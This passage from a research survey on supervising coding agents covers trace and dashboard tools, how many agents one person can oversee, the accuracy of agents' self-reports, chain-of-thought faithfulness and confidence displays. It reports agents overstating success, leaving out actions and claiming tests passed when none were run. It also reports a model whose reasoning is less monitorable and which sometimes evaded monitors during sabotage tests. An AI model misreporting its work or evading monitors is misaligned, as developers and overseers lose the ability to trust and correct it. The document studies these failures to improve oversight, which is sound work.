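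Eight more people, all experienced with coding agents, used the whole system for two assigned projects and then for some of their own work. They gave it 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and six of them spent most of their time in the trace panel. There was no comparison group, so these results are little evidence of how many errors they caught. One participant did find out why his task had failed. He had asked for a web page comparing two interface techniques, and the agent never produced it. He opened the three red nodes and found that the first marked a temporary limit on web searches that had done no harm. The final node's summary showed that the other two both occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files.

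Another participant disliked the colours the agent had chosen for a meal-planning app. He went back to the point just before it started building and told it to settle the design with him first. He already knew what was wrong from looking at the app, but the trace helped him choose where to resume so that he kept the earlier discussion of features.

*Beyond Autocomplete* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotLens, a tool designed for the coding agent Kilo Code that starts from the changed files instead of the agent's actions. When the agent finishes, a side panel lists each modified file with a short account of what changed and why it matters, and a click takes the developer to the code. The developer can also request a second analysis of a particular change. It shows existing functions, classes or documents that probably influenced the change, the coding conventions it follows,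 and alternative approaches with their trade-offs.

The word "probably" is needed because CopilotLens works only from the agent's finished output, and an AI model reconstructs the reasons afterwards. Ye and colleagues chose this approach so that the tool would work with any model, including those with closed internals. The links to existing code are still useful, because the developer can open a file and see whether the new code resembles it, but they don't show that the agent used that file, or even read it. The analysis also concentrates on the code that may have shaped a change, whereas the developer of the task service needs to know what the change will affect. The later discussion of code review covers tools that map those effects.

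Ye and colleagues left the evaluation of CopilotLens for later work, so there is no evidence yet on whether it helps anyone find errors. The web study gives some reason for concern, because CopilotLens provides a tidy explanation of each file with supporting links, and similar material made participants in that study more confident in wrong answers.

### Several agents at once

Many developers now have several traces to look at, rather than the single trace assumed so far. The 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed in June 2026 estimated that they did 45% of their coding with more than one agent session running, most often three. They were researchers, engineers and interns at one company, chosen for their experience with this way of working, so the figure is higher than it would be for developers in general. They usually started a second session because they were waiting for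 the first. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. They forgot what they had asked for in which window, and sometimes found that an agent had been idle, waiting for them to answer a question.

ParallelPilot is a web application that runs alongside the developer's usual tools and tries to take over this bookkeeping. It has three parts:

- The planning view takes a list of tickets, each describing one piece of work, and shows which can run together. If two tickets change the same file, or one needs the other's result, it recommends doing them in sequence. The developer can revise the plan before starting the agents.
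- The run-logger saves each session at three levels of detail, from the raw record to a medium-length history of changes and decisions to a one-line summary.
- The dashboard gives every task a card. A card is blue while the agent runs, blinks yellow when the agent needs an answer and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. A button opens the agent's terminal so that the developer can reply there.

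Suppose the developer of the task service also wants to sort tasks by date, which means editing the same handler. The planning view should put the two tickets one after the other. It would also show her at a glance when the first agent stopped to ask about installing a package.

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 researchers and engineers, nearly all of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each participant worked on two small applications, with six tickets and 20 minutes for each. They used ParallelPilot for one application and only GitHub Copilot for the other.

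| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when an agent finished or needed them (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

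The first five differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. Participants completed 63% more tickets per minute and found it much easier to see which agent needed their attention, but they did not feel noticeably more able to correct an agent. With 16 participants, a modest improvement in control could have failed to reach significance. Nine participants saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot and three found it easier with the ordinary setup.

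Completed tickets could also contain mistakes, because the instructions didn't require anyone to review code and the researchers only lightly checked that each reported change was there. They did not measure whether participants noticed mistakes. So the study shows that people can keep more agents busy with ParallelPilot, but not whether they would let more bad code through. It also can't separate the effect of the display from that of the automatic planning. ParallelPilot used a strong model to work out how the tickets depended on each other, and that may account for much of the gain.

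Some participants thought they understood less with the dashboard. It showed them what each agent was doing, so they no longer had to remind themselves, and a few realised that this tedious work had kept them familiar with the code. One called it "giving up my internal representation." Another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely, because seeing the plan made them want to keep moving. These comments come from a 20-minute exercise, but the problem they describe is real. A developer who knows that an agent has stopped still needs to understand its task well enough to give it a useful answer.

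### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers who study robots have asked this question for more than twenty years. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that word for the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. (They prefer to call this interaction effort, because most of it is thinking and is hard to time.) The estimate is:

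fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 12 minutes, and the developer needs 3 minutes to read its final message and type the next instruction. She can handle four other agents while the first one works, so her fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5.

That calculation leaves out the review. If she spends another 9 minutes reading the diff, her interaction time is 12 minutes and her fan-out falls to 12 ÷ 12 + 1 = 2. A more capable agent may not help much. If it works for 24 minutes and produces twice as much code, the review takes 18 minutes. With the 3 minutes for messages, her fan-out is 24 ÷ 21 + 1, or about 2.1. An agent that writes code for longer usually leaves more to read, whereas a robot that has driven to the right place needs little further inspection. Fan-out for code can rise substantially only if review time grows more slowly than the agent's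 working time.

The formula also overestimates how many agents a person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, since the operator has to remember the state of each one. If our developer goes back to reading only closing messages but needs an extra minute to recall what each of her five agents was doing, her fan-out drops from 5 to 4. ParallelPilot's summaries and dashboard could reduce that extra minute, but they do little to shorten the 9 minutes of reading. The average peak of 3.25 agents in Long and colleagues' study is probably too high for work that needs careful checking, because the participants had no obligation to review anything.

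The task can also limit how many agents help. Olsen and Goodrich note that extra robots are useless if there are only two targets to reach or if the robots get in each other's way. Agents working on two tickets that change the same file also get in each other's way, and adding a third agent won't finish the tickets sooner.

Neglect time is hard to measure. A robot can move quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end, and Olsen and Goodrich warn that it will look effective until it has to turn back. A coding agent that misread the request at minute four will keep editing files and passing tests while its dashboard card stays blue. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can actually manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could run, and the new model predicts a larger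 shortfall as the gap between those times grows. If the developer leaves an agent alone for 12 minutes but only the first 4 are productive, and she still spends 12 minutes on review and messages, the formula gives 4 ÷ 12 + 1, or about 1.3 agents.

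## Is the agent's own account of its work reliable?

A developer running several agents may read little more than each one's closing message, the self-report. To rely on it, she needs to know whether it describes the agent's actions completely and accurately, which she can check against the action log. She also needs to know whether the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the agent's decisions, but no log records those.

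### How much of the work a self-report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured the coverage of self-reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. It holds 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. (SWE-chat also supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data, so the two studies overlap.)

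For each session, they compared the plan, the action log and the agent's last message to the user. A language model split the plan into steps and the last message into claims. Simple rules then sorted the steps, claims and logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Two of their measures are:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) ÷ (all logged actions)

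P is the plan, |P| is the number of steps in it, and L is the log. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which here is the largest number of planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order, even if other steps come between them. Divergence is 0 if the agent did all the planned steps in order and 1 if it did none of them.

Suppose that in the priority-filter task the agent planned to edit the handler, edit the service file, add tests, run them, and look for other code that calls `list_tasks`. It skipped the last step and reported, "Added priority filtering; all tests pass."

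| Logged action | Type | Planned step | Claim that refers to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched the repository | Read | – | – |
| Opened the handler | Read | – | – |
| Opened the service file | Read | – | – |
| Edited the handler | Write | 1 | "Added priority filtering" |
| Edited the service file, changing `list_tasks` | Write | 2 | – |
| Installed the package | Run | – | – |
| Added three tests | Write | 3 | – |
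| Ran the tests | Run | 4 | "All tests pass" |

Four of the five planned steps appear in order, so divergence is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The claims refer to two of the eight actions, so omission is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The measures are crude because they compare only types of action. If the plan had put the search for callers first, any of the three early reads would have counted as that step, and divergence would have been 0.

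Across the real sessions, self-reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. The researchers also gave a language model only the self-report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They compared this list with the log using F1, which combines how much of the list was right with how much of the log it covered. The average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

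Both results look worse than they are because the scoring method keeps them low. The typical session had 59 actions and four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action, so a typical self-report could cover at most 7% of the log. In the example, "Added priority filtering" describes two edits but gets credit for one. The recovery score has a similar ceiling. A reader who infers four of the 59 actions and makes no wrong guesses scores only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13.

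The study also compares the last message with every action in the session. The median Claude Code session in Tang and colleagues' data contained five user messages, so the agent may have described much of the earlier work in earlier replies. A developer who read every reply would probably have learned more than these figures suggest.

A sparse self-report is also a weak warning sign. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

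Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether self-reports match the plan more closely than the log. They took the share of the self-report's steps that matched the plan, in order, and subtracted the share that matched the log. The median difference was zero, but the difference grew as execution departed from the plan (a correlation of 0.55). They conclude that agents that abandon their plan still tend to write reports that resemble it. That would be a problem for developers who review the plan instead of the work.

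But part of this correlation is built into the measure. The difference can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because if every planned step appears in the log in order, anything the self-report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. The drift may be real, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

### Which omissions matter

A good summary should arguably leave out most steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a complete self-report would be as long as the log. Someone reviewing the priority filter, for example, doesn't need to know that the agent opened the handler before editing it.

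An omission matters if knowing about it would change what the developer does next. By that test, the example self-report has three serious gaps. It leaves out a change to a function that other code relies on, a package install whose effects may not appear in the diff, and a check the agent planned but never made. The omission rate gives the first two the same weight as opening a file, and it doesn't count the third because a skipped step is not in the log.

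We therefore can't tell from the study how often self-reports leave out something important. It found 1,148 actions (0.3% of the total) that matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders, but it doesn't report how many of these the agents mentioned. An agent that mentioned all of them and little else would have a very high omission rate and still be quite useful.

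Agents often seem to skip checks. *Soei* (2026), which describes a tool for recording evidence of agents' work, examined 893 episodes in which agents edited code. In about one in four, the agent handed back control without any independent check after its last edit. This figure is rough because an earlier version of the classifier put it at 42% and was wrong in 10 of the 30 "unverified" cases the team audited. Agents also seldom report such gaps. Only about 5% of the claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data concerned something the agent had not done.

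### Whether the claims are true

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported the claims that simple rules couldn't settle, and 35% of all claims were classed as unsupported. A human coder then checked 99 of the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 66 of those claims, and the coder accepted 36. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

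The researchers rightly draw no conclusion from the 35%, so their study is evidence that agents leave things out, not that they lie. One agent did report that all tests passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Even this may not have been a lie, since the log doesn't show whether the agent meant to mislead.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better answer from the same collection. One researcher compared each of 435 self-reports with the records of the work, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the self-reports (37%), but caution that this doesn't estimate the rate for the whole collection. The accuracy scores they publish for an automatic detector imply that about one in five individual claims was faulty. Most claims were therefore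 sound, which is partly why the faulty ones are easy to miss.

Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69%, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and told the user it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next try. The set excludes errors that nobody noticed, which may be of different kinds.

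Accuracy also seems to depend on what the agent is describing. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) fact-checked Claude's replies from the development of one 21,000-line program. They were accurate 94% of the time when Claude reported or verified a fact, 89% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem and 79% when it proposed a design fix. One project can't establish general rates, but these results are a reason to check an agent's diagnosis more carefully than its list of edited files.

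### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out reasoning text before they act or answer, and some interfaces display it. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. A common test is to plant a hint. In the version that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then gets the same question with an added line stating that a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning text mentions the hint.

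Models often don't mention a hint that influenced their answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which the faithfulness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 was as low as 25% for some types of hint. The final answer can omit the hint even when the reasoning mentions it. Using a rough keyword search, *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. A developer who reads only the closing explanation could miss a reason that the model gave earlier.

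The exact rates are doubtful. *Lie to Me* scored faithfulness in two ways and got overall rates of 70% and 83%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning text can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its answer. That paper used small and medium-sized models, and hint experiments generally use quiz questions, not long coding tasks. Still, these experiments show that a plausible explanation can leave out the factor that changed the answer. In the priority-filter task, for example, the agent might have changed `list_tasks` because an outdated comment recommended it, and then explained the change as a way to keep the code simple.

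The user may not even see the original reasoning text. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and the median passage was 40 characters, or about seven words. They infer that the logs held summaries. An interface that displays such text shows a shortened version of an account that may already have left out the agent's real reason.

Reasoning text has also become less useful for catching misbehaviour in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a person or monitoring program can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning text. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra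 has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers asked it to do certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and overall Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. So the statement is not evidence that Astra misleads ordinary developers about their code. But a developer may see only a seven-word summary of the reasoning, while a company's own monitors can read the full text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that Astra's architecture would set a precedent and that other companies would take it further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

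Interface designers can be sure that the model wrote the displayed text and that the surrounding program recorded the displayed actions, but not that the text explains the actions. A heading such as "Agent's explanation" is therefore more accurate than "Why this changed". Reasoning text is still worth showing because it sometimes exposes a mistake. For example, a developer who reads "I'll assume nothing else calls `list_tasks`" knows to check for other callers. Reasoning text that contains nothing alarming is only weak evidence that the work is correct.

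### Linking each claim to its evidence

Some designs make the agent's account easier to check by linking each claim to a record that the model can't simply make up, such as a log entry, a test result or a changed line. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a program that runs beside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and copies its messages, tool calls and results. A second agent groups these records into steps and phases and draws labelled links between them, for example that a command "produces" a file, a change is "checked by" a test, or a result "supports" a claim. The user can follow the links from a claim in the self-report back to the raw record.

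In one of the two case studies, Codex added a path-finding function to a Python library. Its first version passed the tests. Codex then looked at how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. In its self-report, Codex mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed the two runs separately, with what each had tested. The second agent is the weak point because it may group records wrongly or draw a "supports" link where there is no support, so Kim and colleagues keep the raw records visible. They did not test LEDGER with users.

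*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes marking claims as "unsupported" or "contradicted" so a reviewer can list the doubtful ones first. In its example, an agent writes that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none.

In software, claims about outcomes are the hardest to link to evidence. "Edited the handler" needs a link to the edit, but "all tests pass" needs a link to the run that established it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any outcome claim that isn't backed by such a run. Yang and colleagues propose that the agent also state which version it tested, the test conditions and what remains unchecked. For the priority filter, the agent might write, "The repository's tests pass on the current version. I did not check for callers in other repositories." This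 is much more useful than "all tests pass" and only a sentence longer. Yang and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested how such reports affect readers' decisions.

FaithDetector could check an agent's self-report before the developer sees it. It uses GPT-6 Astra to compare every claim with the earlier records. It caught 87% of the faulty claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were faulty. Given only a one-sentence request, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were faulty. FaithDetector's results are good, but a developer who relied on it would still miss about one faulty claim in eight. The research team also scored it against the team's own annotations, and the detector and the annotations may share the same mistakes.

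The best user test of evidence links comes from web tasks. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, built an interface that picks out the web pages an agent relied on, restores its searches and filters, highlights the relevant text, and lets users click around in the restored pages. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using HANSEL for four and a baseline with source links and the full trace for the other four.

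| Measure | Baseline | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the participant's final answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right final answers, when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Right final answers, when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The gains in speed and confidence were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not. Some participants used the pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others accepted the agent's answer after confirming only that it had taken the expected steps. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did separate them, and found that their linked checklist made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch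 more of those errors. Together, the studies suggest that evidence links save time, but they give little reason to think the links help people find errors.

Links from claims to evidence also can't show what the self-report leaves out, because an omitted action has no claim to click on. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose showing which planned steps the agent never carried out and which of its actions were not in the plan. For the priority filter, the display would list the package install as unplanned and the search for other callers of `list_tasks` as not done. Seeing that the search was not done might remind the developer of her nightly export.

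## Can an interface show where the agent is likely to be wrong?

A developer who can trace every claim to its evidence still has to decide which claims to check. An interface could help by marking the parts of the work most likely to be wrong with a highlight, a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm not sure about this". How much these warnings help her catch errors depends on where they come from, because most available signals measure something other than the chance of an error.

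### Four levels of doubt

In the priority-filter task, the developer's intent is uncertain because "tasks of a given priority" could mean one priority or several. A line of code is uncertain if the handler might treat the priority as text when the database stores it as a number. A step is uncertain if the agent's search of the repository might have missed a relevant file. Even if the intent, code and steps are all right, the success of the whole task is uncertain because the filter could work and the nightly export still break.

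Different kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request but look up information its model lacks. Tools add uncertainty when they return partial or outdated results, and the agent can sometimes resolve this by checking another source. A display of "72% confident" doesn't show the developer which of these problems she has. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) also notes that a single score at the end of a run can't show where the run became less reliable.

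Marking the faulty step is also difficult. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which failures tended to start early and show symptoms late, so the step that looks wrong may come long after the mistake. Language models do not reliably find the mistake either. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested them on records of tool-using agents, and their accuracy at locating the first wrong step dropped noticeably in the longest runs.

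### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model was to write this token after the preceding text | Whether the token is wrong |
| Agreement between repeated attempts | Whether the model reaches the same result again | Mistakes that the model makes every time |
| Stated confidence | The figure the model gives when asked how likely success is | Problems the model hasn't noticed |
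| Separately trained predictor | How much a run resembles earlier successes and failures | New kinds of failure; it also needs many labelled runs |
| Test results | Whether the code does what the tests check | Everything the tests don't check |

Test results are usually the strongest signal because they come from running the code, but every test in the agent's repository still passes after the change to `list_tasks`. The other signals also have practical limits. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) notes that many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, and that repeating a long run is expensive. It can also be hard to tell whether two attempts agree, because their diffs can differ even when both work. For example, one might filter the tasks in the handler and the other in the database query.

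### Highlighting improbable code

Token probability was an obvious place to start, since code models already produce it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the first experiment on whether highlighting improbable tokens helps programmers. The experiment predates today's agents and used single blocks of suggested code.

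The researchers gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python exercises, each with a faulty solution from Codex, an early OpenAI code model. The programmers had ten minutes to fix each solution. One solution had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 69%, and one had highlights on tokens that a programmer was likely to edit. To find the likely edits, the researchers had earlier asked nine other programmers to correct the same solutions, with six working on each, and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

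| Average result | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit. Highlighting tokens likely to be edited helped, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Compared with no highlights, the only statistically significant effect was that participants added fewer characters. The time saving narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066), and the differences in test results could be due to chance. Participants were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. The ten-minute limit may have hidden some of the benefit, because 44% of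 attempts ran out of time with likely edits highlighted, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions.

The two kinds of highlight also had different effects on what people changed. People left 54% of the likely-edit tokens unchanged without highlights and 35% with them. For improbable tokens, the figure only fell from 77% to 74%. One participant reported having "completely ignored" the improbable-token highlights because there were so many that they were noise.

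An interface that highlights improbable tokens often marks correct code, because equally good continuations share the probability between them. If four variable names are equally likely, each gets 25%, and the interface highlights whichever one the model picks. In coding exercises, such highlights appeared on correct uses of ordinary words such as "class", "if" and "return". A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong token. In an exercise on writing numbers in base 7, Codex added an unwanted "0" to every answer, and the interface highlighted correct code instead of the error.

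The researchers built the likely-edit highlights from corrections people had made to the same code. A product would have to predict corrections that nobody has made yet, and would probably do worse. Even these highlights didn't lead everyone to a correct fix. Deleting the highlighted "0" made the base-7 program pass all the supplied tests, but it still failed in one case that they didn't cover. Three of the nine people with likely-edit highlights submitted this incomplete fix, as did three of the ten with highlights on improbable tokens and two of the eleven with no highlights. Those with likely-edit highlights submitted it soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average. That may be a sign of overreliance, but three people are too few to establish it.

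Developers like the idea of uncertainty displays. In *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) showed 12 developers animated slides of three designs: highlights on low-confidence tokens, a confidence score for each suggested solution, and a rating of the tool's familiarity with each file. One developer said the highlights would show where to review the logic more closely. The scores were harder to interpret, and one comment was that a solution rated at 20% could still be "a win" if it needed only five lines changed. One developer feared that the ratings would lead people to accept suggestions without thinking, or to reject good ones.

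These are opinions about slides, so they don't show that any of the designs worked. But they do identify a real problem with percentages, which leave out how serious an error would be. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about agents. Opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, but sending an email to the wrong person may not be, even if both mistakes are equally likely.

### How to score a confidence figure

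A confidence figure can be too high on average, or it can be no higher for good work than for bad. Three common scores capture these faults differently:

- **Calibration error** groups predictions with similar confidence, takes the gap between the average confidence and the share that were right in each group, and averages the gaps. Zero is best.
- **AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher figure than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.
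- **The Brier score** is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and the score reflects both faults.

Suppose an agent makes five changes, three right and two wrong, and three displays rate them.

| Display | Rating of the right changes | Rating of the wrong changes | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
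| Always 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Always 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Varies | 80% | 30% | 0.24 | 1 | 0.06 |

With "always 90%", each right change adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total for the five changes is 1.65, so the average is 0.33.

AUROC matters more than calibration if a display is meant to direct the developer's attention. The display that always shows 60% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help her choose which changes to check. With the varying display, she would find both errors by checking the two changes with the lowest ratings, even though it is poorly calibrated.

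Something close to "always 60%" occurs in practice. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested small coding models on command-line tasks. After statistical adjustment, the token probabilities of one model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, had a calibration error of only 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Trained predictors did better. For another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the best predictor reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.51 for token probabilities. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also found that adjusting confidence scores after the fact greatly improved the Brier score, but the adjusted scores were barely more informative than the average pass rate.

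### Why step-by-step reliability doesn't simply multiply

An interface might try to calculate the chance that a whole run succeeds from the reliability of its steps. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps. Small error rates therefore matter in long runs, but real agents can do much better or worse than this calculation predicts.

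One reason is that agents can recover from mistakes. If an agent makes a faulty edit, sees the error message and fixes it, the step failed but the task may still succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results from SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once an edit had failed.

Errors also tend to cluster. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studied models' reasoning texts and not coding agents, 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.1% of those that followed a correct one. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs without any errors. For example, 100 runs of 50 steps with 98% of all steps correct contain 100 errors. If the errors are independent, about 36 runs have none. If they all fall in ten runs, the other 90 have none.

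*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 completed long chains of dependent API tasks more often than its results on separate segments would predict. It completed 94.9% of the segments when it did them separately, which predicts success on about 35% of chains with 20 segments, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Some of the difference comes from the grading, which checked the final segment but only the essential parts of the earlier ones, so the true gap is probably smaller.

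When steps depend on each other, multiplying their chances of success can give an estimate that is too low or too high. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin flip, so each succeeds half the time. If both succeed on heads, the chance that both succeed is 50%, but multiplication gives 25%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, they never both succeed, but multiplication still gives 25%. The signature change in the priority-filter task resembles the second case, since the edit that makes the filter work also makes the export fail.

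If each step's confidence figure is the chance that the step succeeds given that every earlier step did, multiplying the figures gives the chance that the whole run succeeds. An agent's confidence in its current step usually isn't that probability, because an earlier mistake may have gone undetected. Estimating the whole run's chance of success directly is therefore better, and several recent studies do this.

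### How well agents predict success on whole tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require an average of 107 changed lines across about four files. A second agent using the same model estimated the chance of success either before the attempt, when it could see only the task and the repository, or afterwards, when it could also see the finished changes. In one version of the later review, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

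| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Brier score after the run | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score from always giving the true success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

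The last row is calculated from the success rates. A developer who knew a model's success rate and used it as the estimate for every task would have scored better than any of the reviewing agents.

The predictions were also poor at separating good work from bad, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 after the run. AUROC was slightly higher before the run for all three models, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch can raise the reviewing model's confidence just by looking plausible, which is also a common problem for human reviewers.

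A live confidence meter would have been no more helpful. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the run to 17% three-quarters of the way through, and it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded. Agreement between models was also misleading. Before the run, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

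Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. For GPT, the estimates fell by about the same amount for working and failing patches, so they didn't distinguish the two any better. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for failing patches, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The reviewer's explanations may be more useful than the lower estimates. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer that looked for bugs gave it 25% and explained that another function would drop the new field from the response. The patch did fail. Unlike the 25% estimate, that explanation is something a developer can check by opening the function.

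King and colleagues' method uses such reasons more systematically. A language model reads a finished run and splits the claim "the task succeeded" into smaller claims, such as "the bug is fixed" and "the change introduced no new defects". It attaches evidence from the run to each claim and labels that evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. The model then estimates the probability of each claim, and the program multiplies these probabilities. Five claims at 90% each give a 59% probability that the task succeeded. This again assumes that the claims are independent, which King and colleagues accept is only an approximation.

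They tested it on 306 harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks. The agents used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, and solved about 73% of the problems. A separate model, Qwen-3.8 27B, judged the finished runs.

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a confidence figure | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Make ten judgements and count the share that say "success" | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
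| Probability that the judging model gives to the agent's final action | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Estimate each claim and multiply | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Always give the average success rate | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

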